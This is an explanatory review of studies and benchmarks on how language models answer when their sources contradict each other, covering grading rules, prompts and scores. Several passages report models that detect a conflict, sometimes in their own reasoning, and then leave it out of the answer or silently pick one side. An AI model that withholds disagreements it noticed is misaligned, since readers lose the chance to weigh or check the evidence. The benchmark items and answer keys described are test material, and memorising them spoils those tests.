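It becomes clear only then that the second passage implies a different number of survivors from the first. The text never states that second number, so a model that looks for two different numbers of survivors won't find it.

To be graded correct, a response has to give both answers, show that they contradict each other, and favour neither. In one of the researchers' grading examples, the question is the age of the world's oldest living person, which is 115 in one source and 117 in another. "Either 117 years old or 115 years old" is correct. "Both 115 years old and 117 years old" is incorrect, because a person can't be both ages at once. A response is partially correct if it gives only one of the ages, or gives both but prefers one. The partially correct category therefore includes both responses that hide the conflict and responses that report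 it but take a side.

The conflict-aware prompt tells the model to examine the passages carefully and give a short answer that reflects all of them, "even if the answer contains contradictory information". This wording is weaker than the sentence Nachshoni and colleagues added, because it allows a contradictory answer without asking for one.

Two of the researchers graded each answer to 55 items, then dropped seven items whose contradictions were unclear. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the remaining 48. The last column comes from a separate test, in which the model only had to say whether the passages conflicted and explain why.

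| Model | All items: plain → conflict-aware | Explicit: plain → conflict-aware | Implicit: plain → conflict-aware | Contradiction found when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 10.4 → 43.8 | 13.3 → 60.0 | 5.9 → 17.6 | 77.1 |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.2 → 22.9 | 3.3 → 26.7 | 5.9 → 17.6 | 76.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.1 → 20.8 | 3.3 → 26.7 | 0.0 → 11.8 | 35.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4.2 → 14.6 | 3.3 → 16.7 | 5.9 → 11.8 | 4.2 |
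| GPT-4 | 6.3 → 10.4 | 3.3 → 10.0 | 11.8 → 11.8 | 89.6 |

Llama-3-70B improved the most, from 5 correct answers to 21. Of the 16 it gained, 14 were on explicit contradictions and only 2 on implicit ones. The instruction seems to have made the model more likely to report contradictions that were plain in the text, but it did little to make the model infer implicit ones. GPT-4 went from 3 correct answers to 5, and its score on implicit contradictions didn't change.

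Differences of two or three answers could easily be chance, but a larger run gave a similar picture. Hou and colleagues used Llama-3-70B as an automatic grader for the conflict-aware prompt on all 253 items. It marked 45.8% of its own answers as correct and 15.0% of GPT-4's. A model that grades itself might be generous, but on the 48 items its total for its own answers matched the human total exactly. (It was far too generous to Mistral-7B, with 39.6% against the human graders' 20.8%.)

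### GPT-4 found contradictions that it left out of its answers

GPT-4 was the best of the five models at finding contradictions but the worst at reporting them with the conflict-aware prompt, which makes the last column of the table hard to reconcile with the others. When asked whether the passages contained "conflicting information that could result in different answers", GPT-4 found the contradiction and explained it reasonably about 88% of the time, according to Hou and colleagues' summary (their detailed results have 89.6%). It found 76.5% of the implicit contradictions. When asked for an answer based on the same passages, it met the grading rule about one time in ten.

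GPT-4's detection score somewhat overstates its ability, because it also reported conflicts in many pairs of passages that the researchers had edited to agree. Even so, its explanations were mostly sound, which a tendency to answer yes wouldn't account for. Hou and colleagues write that all five models did better at detecting contradictions than at answering the questions, but Mixtral found 4.2% of the contradictions when asked and answered 14.6% of the questions correctly.

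The newest published run on WikiContradict covers only detection. In *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a language model checks each new document against stored ones before it enters a searchable collection. The model found 67.4% of the contradictions, including 75.2% of the explicit ones and 53.6% of those that need reasoning. GPT-4's figures were higher, but its prompt included the question, which indicated where to look. The newer model checks documents before anyone has asked a question, so its lower figures don't show that models have become worse.

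**Reliance on memory.** Hou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 gained little from the conflict-aware prompt because it is "stubborn" and falls back on what it learned in training. They cite a test in which GPT-4 was given one passage at a time and sometimes ignored it. This evidence is thin. Given only the second passage of each pair, GPT-4 answered 87.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 92.7% for Llama-3-70B. These percentages fit a set of 41 questions, in which case the two models differ by two answers. Mistral-7B scored lower than GPT-4 on this test, at 82.9%, yet gained more from the conflict-aware prompt.

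GPT-4's answers without any passage also count against this explanation. They included at least one of the two answers for 60.4% of the items. With both passages and the conflict-aware prompt, 81.3% of GPT-4's answers were partially correct, meaning that they gave only one of the two answers or favoured one. So for at least a fifth of the items, GPT-4 favoured one side even though its answer from memory had matched neither.

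Some models reported both answers but lost credit for choosing between them. Hou and colleagues saw this most often in Mistral-7B, which gave both answers and explained why one was wrong. Stanford AIMS Lab's *WikiContradict* page reproduces the five models' answers to twelve of the items, though it doesn't identify the prompt behind each one. On the range of a flamethrower, Mistral-7B chose 2 metres over 5 and suggested that the longer figure might be due to the upward direction of the flame. Llama-2-70B wrote that Paul McCole was born "on February 1, 1972, and February 10, 1972", a merged answer, which the grading rule counts as incorrect. A more lenient rule would give both models some credit for mentioning the second answer.

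It would probably do much less for GPT-4. In eleven of the twelve examples, GPT-4 gives a single answer with no hint of disagreement, such as "Paul McCole was born on 1 February 1972." In the other, it says the Baltic counts as a mediterranean sea but mentions that some definitions differ. Hou and colleagues likewise report that models typically relied on one passage and disregarded the other. They saw no sign that the order of the passages decided which one.

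A habit of giving a single answer is the explanation that best fits GPT-4's errors. Most questions have one answer, and the prompt requested a short one. GPT-4 replied in a single sentence, as it might have done if the passages had agreed. The prompt allowed for contradictory information, but a model could give one date and still appear to follow the instruction. The detection prompt asked only about the contradiction, so a model could not answer it without addressing the contradiction.

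### When the prompt supplies a word for conflict

If GPT-4 left out contradictions because nothing in the prompt required it to mention them, a more definite instruction should help. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) tests this, although its contradictions are artificial. The researchers took 150 questions from each of ten reading-comprehension data sets and had a language model rewrite the accompanying text to support a different answer. They then gave the model under test both versions together. In one item, the first document calls the tiger in *Life of Pi* Richard Parker and the second calls it William Shakespeare. Three crowd workers checked each item, and the researchers kept it only if most of them found it valid, which left 1,500 items.

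The model is prompted to give the exact answer using only the supplied text, but if "there is conflicting information or multiple answers in the context", then "the answer should be 'conflict'". A reply counts as correct if it contains this word or, under a looser scoring rule, a phrase with a similar meaning, even if it includes neither of the competing answers.

OpenAI's GPT-4 models, including GPT-4 Turbo, which Hou and colleagues call GPT-4, averaged 89.35% on this task, so this family of models was plainly able to report conflicts in an answer. FaithEval is easier in some ways, since a language model wrote its contradictions and its scoring accepts one word where WikiContradict requires two balanced answers. But the gap between 10% and 89% is wide, and the instruction is a likely reason for much of it. FaithEval's prompt specifies exactly what to write when the sources disagree, so a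 single answer would break the instruction.

A definite instruction wasn't enough for Microsoft's small Phi-3 models, which averaged 5.8% with the same wording. The three best models were all proprietary and scored well ahead of the open ones. Most models did about as well on the rewritten text alone as on the original, so the difficulty came from combining the two. Cohere's Command R, for example, answered 81% of the questions correctly from the original text and 88% from the rewritten one. Asking for a brief answer followed by step-by-step reasoning improved the results across model families.

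Developers still use these 1,500 items. *Thomson* (2026) includes them in a set of tests because legal work requires a model to detect contradictions in the documents a search returns.

A reader who asks for the tiger's name and gets only the word "conflict" learns that the sources disagree but not what name either one gives. That may be enough for a program that passes difficult cases to a person. The sentence from Nachshoni and colleagues is more useful for most readers because it is an instruction to give every answer and identify the ones that conflict.

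### The same gap in newer models

*ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap when users' own requirements contradict each other, as when an email must have exactly five sentences and also at least ten. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected such conflicts with an F1 of 87.3% but alerted the user in only 45% of cases. When there were one or two conflicts, GPT-4o went ahead without mentioning them 97.5% of the time.

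Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Arbitration*, gave five small and mid-sized models two opposing personas at once, such as a risk-seeking and a risk-averse adviser, with no rule about which took priority. When they asked whether the two personas were compatible, 96% of the replies mentioned a conflict or tension. When they gave the models an ordinary task, such as deciding whether to bet a day's income on a horse race, half did. The stronger statement that the two personas can't both be satisfied appeared in 33% of replies to the direct question and 7% of replies to the tasks.

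These models had learned no facts in training that would favor one persona, and the researchers counted mentions without grading balance. A gap still appeared, which makes it less likely that memory or a strict grading rule is the main cause in general. The comparison is imperfect because a question about compatibility can prompt the model to look for problems, and because conflicting personas differ from conflicting facts.

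In Lee and colleagues' tests, models more often gave each persona its own part of the answer when the prompt named the personas one after the other ("As A", then "As B"). When the prompt fused their traits into a single description, the models more often followed one persona and dropped the other. This change in framing had almost nine times as much effect as ordinary rewording. Wang and colleagues' best prompt for distinct answers also kept the two sides separate.

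A model that omits a conflict from its answer may have detected it and left it out, or may never have compared the two statements. The results from Luo and colleagues suggest that both happen. Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro often noted a conflict in their reasoning and then left it out of their answers. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged far more conflicts in its answers than in its reasoning, so a model may have detected a conflict even if its written reasoning doesn't mention it. In some cases, asking a model directly whether a false document was plausible was a less sensitive test than giving it a task that relied on the document, because the model rated the document as fully plausible when asked but then objected to it during the task.

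Reporting a conflict doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. All five models in that study were more likely to keep the correct answer when they flagged the conflict, but Gemini and Qwen sometimes flagged it and still adopted the document's false claim. WikiContradict would grade such an answer as partially correct, the same as an answer that never mentions the conflict. The flagged answer would be more useful to a reader because it gives them a reason to check.

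## Search results: fitting the answer to the reason sources disagree

Reporting a disagreement is not always the best way to answer. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) tests how models follow instructions when a company's document search is imperfect. It illustrates its grading with a memo that puts an event on 28 October at 10 am and a website notice that reschedules it to 29 October at 3 pm. A reply that gives only 28 October scores 0, while one that begins "There is a conflict regarding the date" and lists both dates scores 1. A reply that gave only 29 October, the correct date, would presumably also score 0, because the credit is for reporting the conflict.

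Cattan and colleagues object to using one rule for every conflict. Earlier researchers each wrote prompts for a single kind of conflict. Hou and colleagues prompted models to report contradictions, Liu, Ning and colleagues assumed that one answer was right, and others looked only for the most recent information. Each approach suits its own kind, but when a search assistant receives a query, it isn't yet clear which kind will come up. Wang and colleagues' proposal to return the competing answers and let the user choose has the same weakness, since it gives an out-of-date figure the same standing as the current one.

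Some readers dislike that treatment. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), people rated AI answers on political topics. One reason they gave for disliking an answer was "false balance", meaning that it treated both sides as possibly right when the evidence clearly favoured one. They also complained of one-sidedness in 49% of the default answers they disliked. A rule that always presents both sides would reduce complaints of one-sidedness but increase complaints of false balance.

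### Five reasons and five kinds of answer

Cattan and colleagues sort search results into five categories by why the results differ. For each category, they set an expected behaviour meant to approximate how a person would handle the same results. The last column gives the number of queries in each category in their test set.

| Category | Example | Expected behaviour | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
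| No conflict | When did the *Titanic* set sail? One page gives 10 April 1912, another gives April 1912. | Answer directly, without alternatives or doubt. | 161 |
| Complementary information | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? Bus lanes can make it faster, but a US study found driving twice as fast. | Combine the partial answers without presenting them as a debate. | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Is fasting good for people with diabetes? Small studies found benefits, but another page advises against it. | Describe the debate and summarise each view neutrally. | 115 |
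| Outdated information | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? Pages give 35, 37 and 38. | Give the most recent figure. Mentioning older ones is optional. | 62 |
| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? One page gives 4 April 2017, another gives 30 May. | Ignore the inaccurate source. | 5 |

The annotators distinguished complementary information from a real conflict by asking whether one person could reasonably agree with all the answers. A person can accept that "CI" in police work stands for either confidential informant or circle inspector, but not that exactly 35 and exactly 38 countries recognise same-sex marriage. The distinction is often less clear. The question about public transport looks like a debate, but both pages can be right because the answer depends on the city.

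Other researchers classify some of these cases differently. Yang and colleagues count a difference in level of detail as a conflict. In one of their medical sources, for example, one line of reasoning about a patient may end in a broad syndrome and another in a specific pathogen, and both can be correct. They expect the model to combine the two and state that they are compatible. Cattan and colleagues would class this as no conflict and expect a direct answer.

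*From Evidence to Judgment* keeps the five categories but also requires the model to say which sources are outdated, correct misinformation and briefly explain why it is wrong. An answer that gave 4 April for *Prison Break* and left out the other page would meet Cattan and colleagues' standard but not this one. Mentioning the wrong date helps readers who have already seen it elsewhere but distracts everyone else. A score for "expected behaviour" therefore depends on which standard the graders applied.

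### How the CONFLICTS test set works

The test set, CONFLICTS, has 458 queries with an average of 9.2 search results each. Cattan and colleagues took the queries from existing collections that were likely to produce disagreement: 162 controversial yes-or-no questions, 146 whose answers depend on place or date, 95 about fast-changing facts, and 55 from QACC. They used results that earlier researchers had collected for the controversial questions and fetched the top ten Google results for the rest. For each result, the model receives the web address, title, snippet, publication date if there is one, and the few hundred words of the page most relevant to the query.

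Two annotators with expertise in linguistics labelled each query independently and then discussed their differences, and a third reviewed the outcome. To save them from reading every page in full, the researchers showed them, as an optional hint, the answer that Gemini 1.5 Pro had drawn from each result separately. The annotators could choose "Other" for a disagreement that fitted none of the categories, but they never did. Where a query had one correct answer, they wrote it down.

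Each category's share depends on how the researchers chose the queries, so it doesn't indicate how often that kind of disagreement occurs in ordinary searches. The annotators found only five cases of misinformation, so results for that category mean very little. The number is probably low because search engines push unreliable pages down the rankings.

*Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References* (Yuan, Kong and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger collection of real web results, covering 1,814 questions, of which 57.2% have explicit contradictions in their results. Its three tasks measure how well a model groups the competing answers, how many it covers, and how well it covers the reasons behind them. None measures whether the form of the answer suits the cause of the disagreement.

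### Four prompts

Cattan and colleagues compared four ways of getting an answer from the same search results:

1. The plain prompt asks for "a high-quality and concise answer" based only on the results, with a citation for each sentence.
2. The two-step prompt first gives the model the five definitions, with examples, and asks it to explain and name the category that fits. A second request repeats the plain prompt and adds a description of the category the model named.
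3. The one-pass prompt also gives the definitions, but the model names the category, explains its choice and writes the answer in a single reply.
4. In the last condition, the researchers skip the classification and add a description of the category that the annotators chose.

The last condition measures how well a model can answer when it is told why the sources differ. A real assistant doesn't have this information, because nobody has labelled its search results.

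Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each answer followed the expected behaviour for its category, using a description of that behaviour and two or three examples each of good and bad answers. It agreed with human judgements 89% of the time on a set of 100 answers. An answer can contain the right fact and still fail. The *Prison Break* answer, for example, failed because it gave both 4 April and 30 May in an attempt to reconcile a correct source with a mistaken one.

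| Model | Plain | One pass | Two steps | Correct category supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 59.4% | 76.2% | 71.6% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.0% | 69.4% | 75.3% | 87.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.2% | 68.3% | 67.5% | 90.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.7% | 69.9% | 75.1% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.2% | 70.0% | 74.9% | 88.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 68.3% | 73.6% | 76.6% | 89.3% |

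With the plain prompt, 59.4% to 68.3% of answers followed the expected behaviour, depending on the model. Cattan and colleagues report average gains of 5.5 points for the one-pass prompt, 9 for the two-step prompt and 24 when the model was given the correct category. They found little change in how often the answers contained the correct fact. The one-pass scores in the table, however, average 6.8 points above the plain prompt, mainly because Gemma gained 16.8. Four of the six models did better with two steps than with one pass.

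### Most of the gain is on contested questions

The scores behind the average differ widely between categories. The next table gives the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers. Cattan and colleagues saw similar trends in the other models.

| Category | Plain | One pass | Two steps | Correct category supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting opinions | 36.2% | 69.8% | 73.3% | 87.9% |
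| Complementary information | 83.3% | 78.1% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated information and misinformation | 74.2% | 78.8% | 75.8% | 80.3% |

On contested questions, the two-step prompt raised the share of acceptable answers from 36.2% to 73.3%, or about 43 more answers. The total over all 458 queries rose by only about 38, because the model barely improved in the other categories and did slightly worse on queries whose sources agreed. Asking the model to name the reason for a disagreement therefore seems to help mainly by making it recognise a debate.

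The plain prompt was for a concise answer and didn't mention disagreement, which may have made contested questions look especially hard. In Hou and colleagues' test, a similar short prompt also led GPT-4 to give a single answer. If the prompt describes a category that requires several viewpoints, a reply with only one doesn't follow the instructions.

For outdated information and misinformation, even giving the model the correct category raised the score by only about six points. A model that knows some pages are out of date still has to compare them to work out which figure is current. The researchers' judge rejected about one answer in five.

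Cattan and colleagues also read 40 of this model's failed answers and found that the mistakes differed by category. On complementary information, the model often gave only one of the correct answers. When asked who has the biggest airport, for example, it named only King Fahd International Airport in Saudi Arabia, which is the largest by land area. A better response added that Atlanta's airport handles the most passengers. On contested questions, the model gave a single viewpoint, or gave several but strongly favoured one.

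When some search results were outdated, the model made the opposite mistake by hedging or listing several possible answers. Asked how many people had been on the International Space Station, it answered in one case that 258 had visited as of May 2022 and that "other sources" put the number above 260, as if the sources disagreed. A better response gave the latest figure in the results, 279 as of March 2024, and identified the lower numbers as older. The model also hedged on queries where the results didn't conflict.

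Telling the model to present every answer would correct its mistakes on airports and contested questions but encourage its mistake on the space station. This is the best evidence against a single rule, although it comes from a small sample and one model.

The opposite rule, always choosing the most credible source, also produces wrong answers. *ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects conflicts, classifies them and handles each type differently. It picks the most credible source when the conflict is factual, favors the newest when the information has changed over time, and presents all the viewpoints when the sources differ in opinion. When the researchers removed the classification step, the system treated every conflict as factual, and the share of correct answers fell from 71.4% to 63.5%. It still detected conflicts equally well, so the drop came from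 handling them wrongly. GPT-4o had inserted the conflicts into the 500 test questions, so the drop may be larger or smaller with real search results.

### Following a category is easier than choosing one

All six models in Cattan and colleagues' test scored between 87.6% and 90.6% when given the correct category. They were much worse at identifying the category themselves. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified 65.3% of the queries correctly, GPT-4o 59.2% and Qwen 2.5 53.1%. A model that answered "no conflict" every time would have been right on 35% of them.

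Qwen was the worst classifier and gained only 3.3 points from the two-step prompt, but it had the highest score of all when the researchers supplied the category, so a model's two abilities can differ widely. Classification accuracy doesn't fully explain the gains from the two-step prompt, because Gemma classified almost as poorly and still gained 12.2 points.

A wrong category can do more harm than none. Suppose that Gemini 2.5 Flash follows a category it has named correctly as often as one that the researchers supply, which is 88.0% of the time. The correctly classified queries then account for this much of its two-step score:

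0.653 × 88.0 = 57.5 points

The other 17.6 points of its 75.1% must come from the 34.7% of queries that it misclassified, so it handled about half of those acceptably, compared with 65.7% of all queries with the plain prompt. This comparison is only rough, because queries that are hard to classify are probably also hard to answer with any prompt. But misclassification can clearly lead to a bad answer, since a model that mistakes an old visitor count for a difference of opinion will follow the description it receives and write up a debate.

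The 24-point gain also needs some qualification. The judge grades an answer by the behaviour that belongs to the correct category, so supplying the category largely reveals how the answer will be graded. It also gives away part of the solution, since the label "misinformation" indicates that at least one source is probably wrong, which is often the hardest thing to find out.

Smaller models may be unable to use this information. In *From Evidence to Judgment*, telling small open models the correct category of disagreement lowered most of their scores if they had no special training. The largest drop, 0.238 on a scale from 0 to 1, was in how well citations supported the models' claims. For models already trained on the categories, telling them the correct one raised their behaviour score by only 0.013.

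The same researchers compared a 40-word prompt with one of 1,965 words that explains the categories and much else. With the longer prompt, the score for expected behaviour rose from 0.737 to 0.811 for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B but fell from 0.727 to 0.660 for Mistral-7B. The prompts differ in too many ways to attribute either change to the categories alone, but a full explanation doesn't help every model.

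### Newer classifiers

In October 2026, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues repeated the classification test for *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026). They used Cattan and colleagues' prompt word for word on 406 of the queries and kept the other 52 for choosing settings. Gemini 2.5 Flash named the correct category for 61.3% of the 406 queries. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is more than a year newer, reached 70.0% but still misclassified three in ten.

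The model's F1 scores were fairly even across the four main categories, at 75.1% for conflicting opinions, 71.8% for no conflict, 68.3% for complementary information and 66.1% for outdated information. It scored 25.0% on misinformation, though that category had only four queries, and it also missed many false sources that the researchers planted.

The study focused on typed decision models, a cheaper kind of classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. Eleven of these models, from seven providers, classified between 50.0% and 67.0% of the queries correctly. Splitting the choice into a series of yes-or-no questions lowered the accuracy of all eleven. The one that the researchers examined closely answered that opposing opinions could all be correct almost as readily as it did for complementary answers.

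These classifiers cost at most $0.41 per thousand queries, compared with $3.65 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also output confidence scores. When Khatri and colleagues passed the least certain quarter of queries to Gemini 3.8 Flash, eight of the eleven combinations did about as well as Gemini 3.8 Flash alone, at 25% to 37% of its cost. At these prices, an assistant could classify every search before answering, if doing so improved its answers.

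### A rerun with two judges

To find out whether it does, Khatri and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write answers with the plain prompt, with categories it had predicted, and with the correct categories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also the judge in the original study, and Gemini 3.8 Flash then judged the answers separately.

| What the answering model received | Cattan and colleagues | Khatri and colleagues, first judge | Khatri and colleagues, second judge |
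|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 65.7% | 87.9% | 91.1% |
| Predicted category | 75.1% | 91.6% | 89.7% |
| Correct category | 88.0% | 95.3% | 96.8% |

With the first judge, the three conditions ranked in the same order as in the original study, but the differences were much smaller. With the second judge, predicted categories lowered the score by 1.5 points, a change small enough to be chance. Correct categories raised the score by 7.4 points with the first judge and 5.7 with the second.

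The plain prompt scored 22 points higher in the rerun than in 2025, even though both studies report using the same answering and judging models. Khatri and colleagues attribute the difference to their judge, which accepted more answers. They wrote their own judging prompt, which had one good and one bad example per category, while the original had two or three of each. The hosted models may also have changed. When Khatri and colleagues repeated the classification test on all 458 queries, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 60.7%, compared with 65.3% in the original study.

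A lenient judge may not be the whole explanation. Two people checked 100 of the new answers without seeing the judge's verdicts and found that about 90% followed the expected behaviour. The published results can't show whether the answers had improved or these two people applied the expected behaviours more generously than the first study's judge had.

Higher scores also leave less room for improvement, so the proportional drop in failures is a more informative comparison. In the original study, supplying the correct category cut the share of failed answers from 34.3% to 12.0%, a reduction of 65%. In the rerun, the reduction was 61% with the first judge and 64% with the second. By this measure, knowing the right category helped about as much in the rerun as in the original study.

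The benefit of a predicted category depends on the judge. Using one reduced failures by 27% in the original study and by 31% with the rerun's first judge, but failures rose slightly with the second judge. The rough calculation used earlier implies that the first judge accepted about 86% of the answers written with a wrong category, close to its 87.9% for the plain prompt. It implies that the second judge accepted only about 79% of them, compared with 91.1% for the plain prompt, so the harm from wrong categories would have cancelled the help from right ones.

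Better classification made little difference at this level. When the answering model received Gemini 3.8 Flash's categories, which were nearly nine points more accurate, its score rose by 0.5 points with the first judge and 1.0 with the second. Neither change is distinguishable from chance. Some classification errors are also harmless; for example, a model that mistakes outdated information for misinformation will still try to give one correct answer.

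It is hard to say which judge to trust. The first agreed with the two human checkers on 92% of the 100 answers and the second on 87%. But a judge that accepted every answer would have agreed on about 90%, so neither figure shows much ability to spot bad answers. The first judge also graded answers from its own model, which it may have favoured. Neither judge was given the search results, so both could assess only whether an answer took the right form and might have passed a balanced summary of views found in none of the sources.

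*From Evidence to Judgment* found that a panel of three judge models agreed only moderately with human reviewers about expected behaviour (a kappa of 0.41). Agreement varied widely by category, from close to chance on misinformation (0.15) to 0.64 on conflicting opinions. Cattan and colleagues also measured their largest gain on contested questions, and in the rerun, correct categories raised the score on those questions from 82.4% to 97.1%.

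## Contested questions: how many viewpoints reach a long answer

A long answer can acknowledge a disagreement and still take one side. Suppose a report on infinite scrolling, where a web page keeps loading as the reader scrolls down, makes 19 claims recommending the technique and one saying that some designers dislike it. A yes-or-no check for whether the report acknowledges disagreement would pass it. Liu and colleagues point out that existing accuracy measures can miss the problem too, because they count a claim as supported if any source supports it, even when another source contradicts it.

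Deployed assistants also give one-sided answers. In September 2025, the researchers asked the search assistant Perplexity whether everyone should get vaccinated. It retrieved reliable pages with differing views, but it answered yes and left out exceptions such as severe allergies.

### Scoring a report claim by claim

To compute ConflictScore, a language model breaks a report into separate claims. It then compares each claim with each source document and labels the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. A document that supports only part of a claim counts as supporting it. For the claim that coffee improves alertness but may disrupt sleep, a page about alertness and a page about sleep both count as support. This rule favours qualified claims over unqualified ones.

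The labels produce two scores:

CS-C = claims that some documents support and others contradict / all claims

CS-R = average over all claims of: contradicting documents / (supporting + contradicting documents)

CS-C is the share of claims on which the sources disagree, and CS-R reflects how much of the evidence goes against the report. Lower is better for both. In one example from Liu and colleagues, an answer's only claim is that the internet standard IPv6 is not fundamentally more secure than the older IPv4. One document supports the claim and five contradict it, so CS-C is 1 and CS-R is 5/6, or 0.83.

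If all six documents contradicted the claim, CS-R would rise to 1 but CS-C would fall to 0, because the sources would no longer disagree. An answer that never mentioned security could score 0 on both. ConflictScore therefore measures how often an answer asserts something contested, not how many viewpoints it includes.

### Stronger instructions, nearly the same scores

For their experiment, Liu and colleagues took 100 controversial yes-or-no questions on which web pages disagree. They replaced each question with a request for a three-paragraph report on its subject. The models received the disagreeing pages and one of three instructions:

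- The plain prompt doesn't mention conflict.
- A brief warning tells the model to "be cautious and hedge accordingly" and to acknowledge any conflicts or differing viewpoints.
- Detailed rules tell it to use phrases such as "some sources suggest", avoid definite claims unless several documents agree, attribute information to its source and acknowledge conflicting views.

| Model | CS-C, plain | CS-C, brief warning | CS-C, detailed rules | CS-R, plain | CS-R, brief warning | CS-R, detailed rules |
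|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 | 0.146 | 0.142 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 | 0.152 | 0.145 | 0.146 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 | 0.171 | 0.164 | 0.185 |

About half of the claims were contested under every instruction. GPT-5.4 Mini improved by 0.011 between the plain prompt and the detailed rules, which would mean one fewer contested claim in every five reports of 20 claims each. Qwen3-32B improved with the brief warning but did worse with the detailed rules than with no warning at all. Each score is an average over only 100 reports and has no margin of error, so any of these changes could be due to chance.

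The scores also roughly indicate which side the models' answers took. For GPT-5.4 Mini with the plain prompt, CS-R divided by CS-C is 0.28, so a typical contested claim had at least two supporting pages for each contradicting one. The models' claims therefore mostly matched the majority of pages.

These results look much worse than those of Nachshoni and colleagues, who got all eight of their models to report more conflicts by adding a sentence to the prompt. But their questions were about the disagreement itself and called for one-sentence answers. A report on a broad subject gives a model many more chances to state something that one of the pages contradicts.

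Some claims may also have been labelled contested by mistake. In a separate check on the same kind of question, Gemini 3.5 Flash found a conflict in about one in six claims that had none. Pages that discuss both sides are especially hard to label because each page gets only one label per claim. One page about whether cats understand human emotions gave evidence for and against, then concluded that cats can't read minds. Gemini labelled it as contradicting the claim, but the data set has it labelled as supporting the claim.

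### How fair attribution can lower the score

Liu and colleagues suggest that the detailed rules did no better than the brief warning because a model that attributes each view to its source may write more claims that each state only one side. They didn't test this explanation. The table shows how three possible sentences could score if two of four pages call infinite scrolling good design and two call it bad.

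| Sentence in the report | Claims extracted | Pages for and against each claim | CS-C | CS-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite scrolling is good design. | 1 | 2 for, 2 against | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sources disagree about whether infinite scrolling is good design. | 1 | 4 for, 0 against | 0 | 0 |
| Page A calls infinite scrolling good design; page B calls it bad. | 2 | 2 for, 2 against | 1 | 0.5 |

The general statement about disagreement can score 0 because every page supports part of it. The attributed sentence is the most informative of the three, but it can score as badly as the flat assertion if the scoring model splits it in two and judges each half only by what it implies about infinite scrolling. A page that criticises the technique doesn't contradict the claim that page A praises it. However, the labelling prompt has no rule for attributed statements, so the scoring model may well ignore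 the attribution.

If so, ConflictScore penalises reports for giving distinct answers, each tied to its source, as Wang and colleagues proposed. The detailed rules call for this kind of sentence, and may have made some reports fairer but worsened their scores.

Attribution is a less convincing explanation for the brief warning's result, because that prompt doesn't ask for attribution and still lowered CS-C in every model, though by less than 0.02. Liu and colleagues suggest merging related statements into fuller claims before scoring. Rescoring the reports this way, or having people read them, would help show how much of the poor result is due to the metric. The scores can still be useful as feedback to a model revising its answer, since they don't need to rank prompts correctly for that purpose.

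### Recognising an opposing view

A model has to recognise an opposing view before it can represent one. Wang and colleagues tested this on 350 situations that raise questions of value, such as giving money to one's son or protesting for Black Lives Matter. They recorded GPT-4 Turbo's view of each situation and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write the opposite view. They then asked whether each of the resulting 700 views conflicted with the model's knowledge.

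The F1 was 0.30 with a bare question, 0.66 with solved examples, and 0.87 with chain-of-thought prompting. Precision was 0.98 with all three prompts, so the improvement came from missing fewer conflicts. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model identified 272 of the 350 opposing views and produced 5 false positives. These scores are close to those from the same researchers' test with altered facts, which suggests that models of that generation could recognise a clash of values about as well as a factual error.

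Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes a model has one firm view of each situation. A model whose view gives weight to both sides might reasonably answer that the opposing view doesn't conflict with its own, and the test would count this as a miss. Many contested questions also have more than two sides.

### Asking people whether an answer represents them

Other researchers count how many viewpoints an answer includes. They call an answer Overton-pluralistic if it includes every view in the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as reasonable. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, define coverage as a fraction:

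Coverage = viewpoints that the answer represents / all viewpoints in the window

A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all questions, with a maximum of 1. To find out which viewpoints exist, the researchers recruited 1,208 people in the United States and asked each person three of 60 questions, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age. Participants wrote their own view and rated, from 1 to 5, how well answers from eight models represented it. They also voted on statements by other participants. Software then grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. An answer covered a viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4 ("mostly represented").

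The models averaged 0.39. On gun control, where the software found six viewpoints, seven of the eight models covered none. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of the six, for a score of 0.33. A second version of the measure weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it. About 66% of the participants held one of the two viewpoints o4-mini covered, so its weighted score was 0.66. The average weighted score was 0.48.

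The models' answers often failed to satisfy even the largest group, so siding with the majority doesn't explain their low scores. A hypothetical model that satisfied only the largest group on every question would have a weighted score of 0.52, higher than seven of the eight models. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings may be noisier in large groups, because people who share a view don't always agree on whether an answer represents it.

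Small groups have a strong effect on the unweighted score. On a question about gay conversion therapy, the software found 13 viewpoints. Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered only two of them and scored 0.15, although 82% of the participants held those two. About 60 people answered each question, so the other 18% were about 11 people, or one for each of the remaining 11 viewpoints. Few readers would want an answer that gave space to each of these, so the weighted score is the better guide in such cases.

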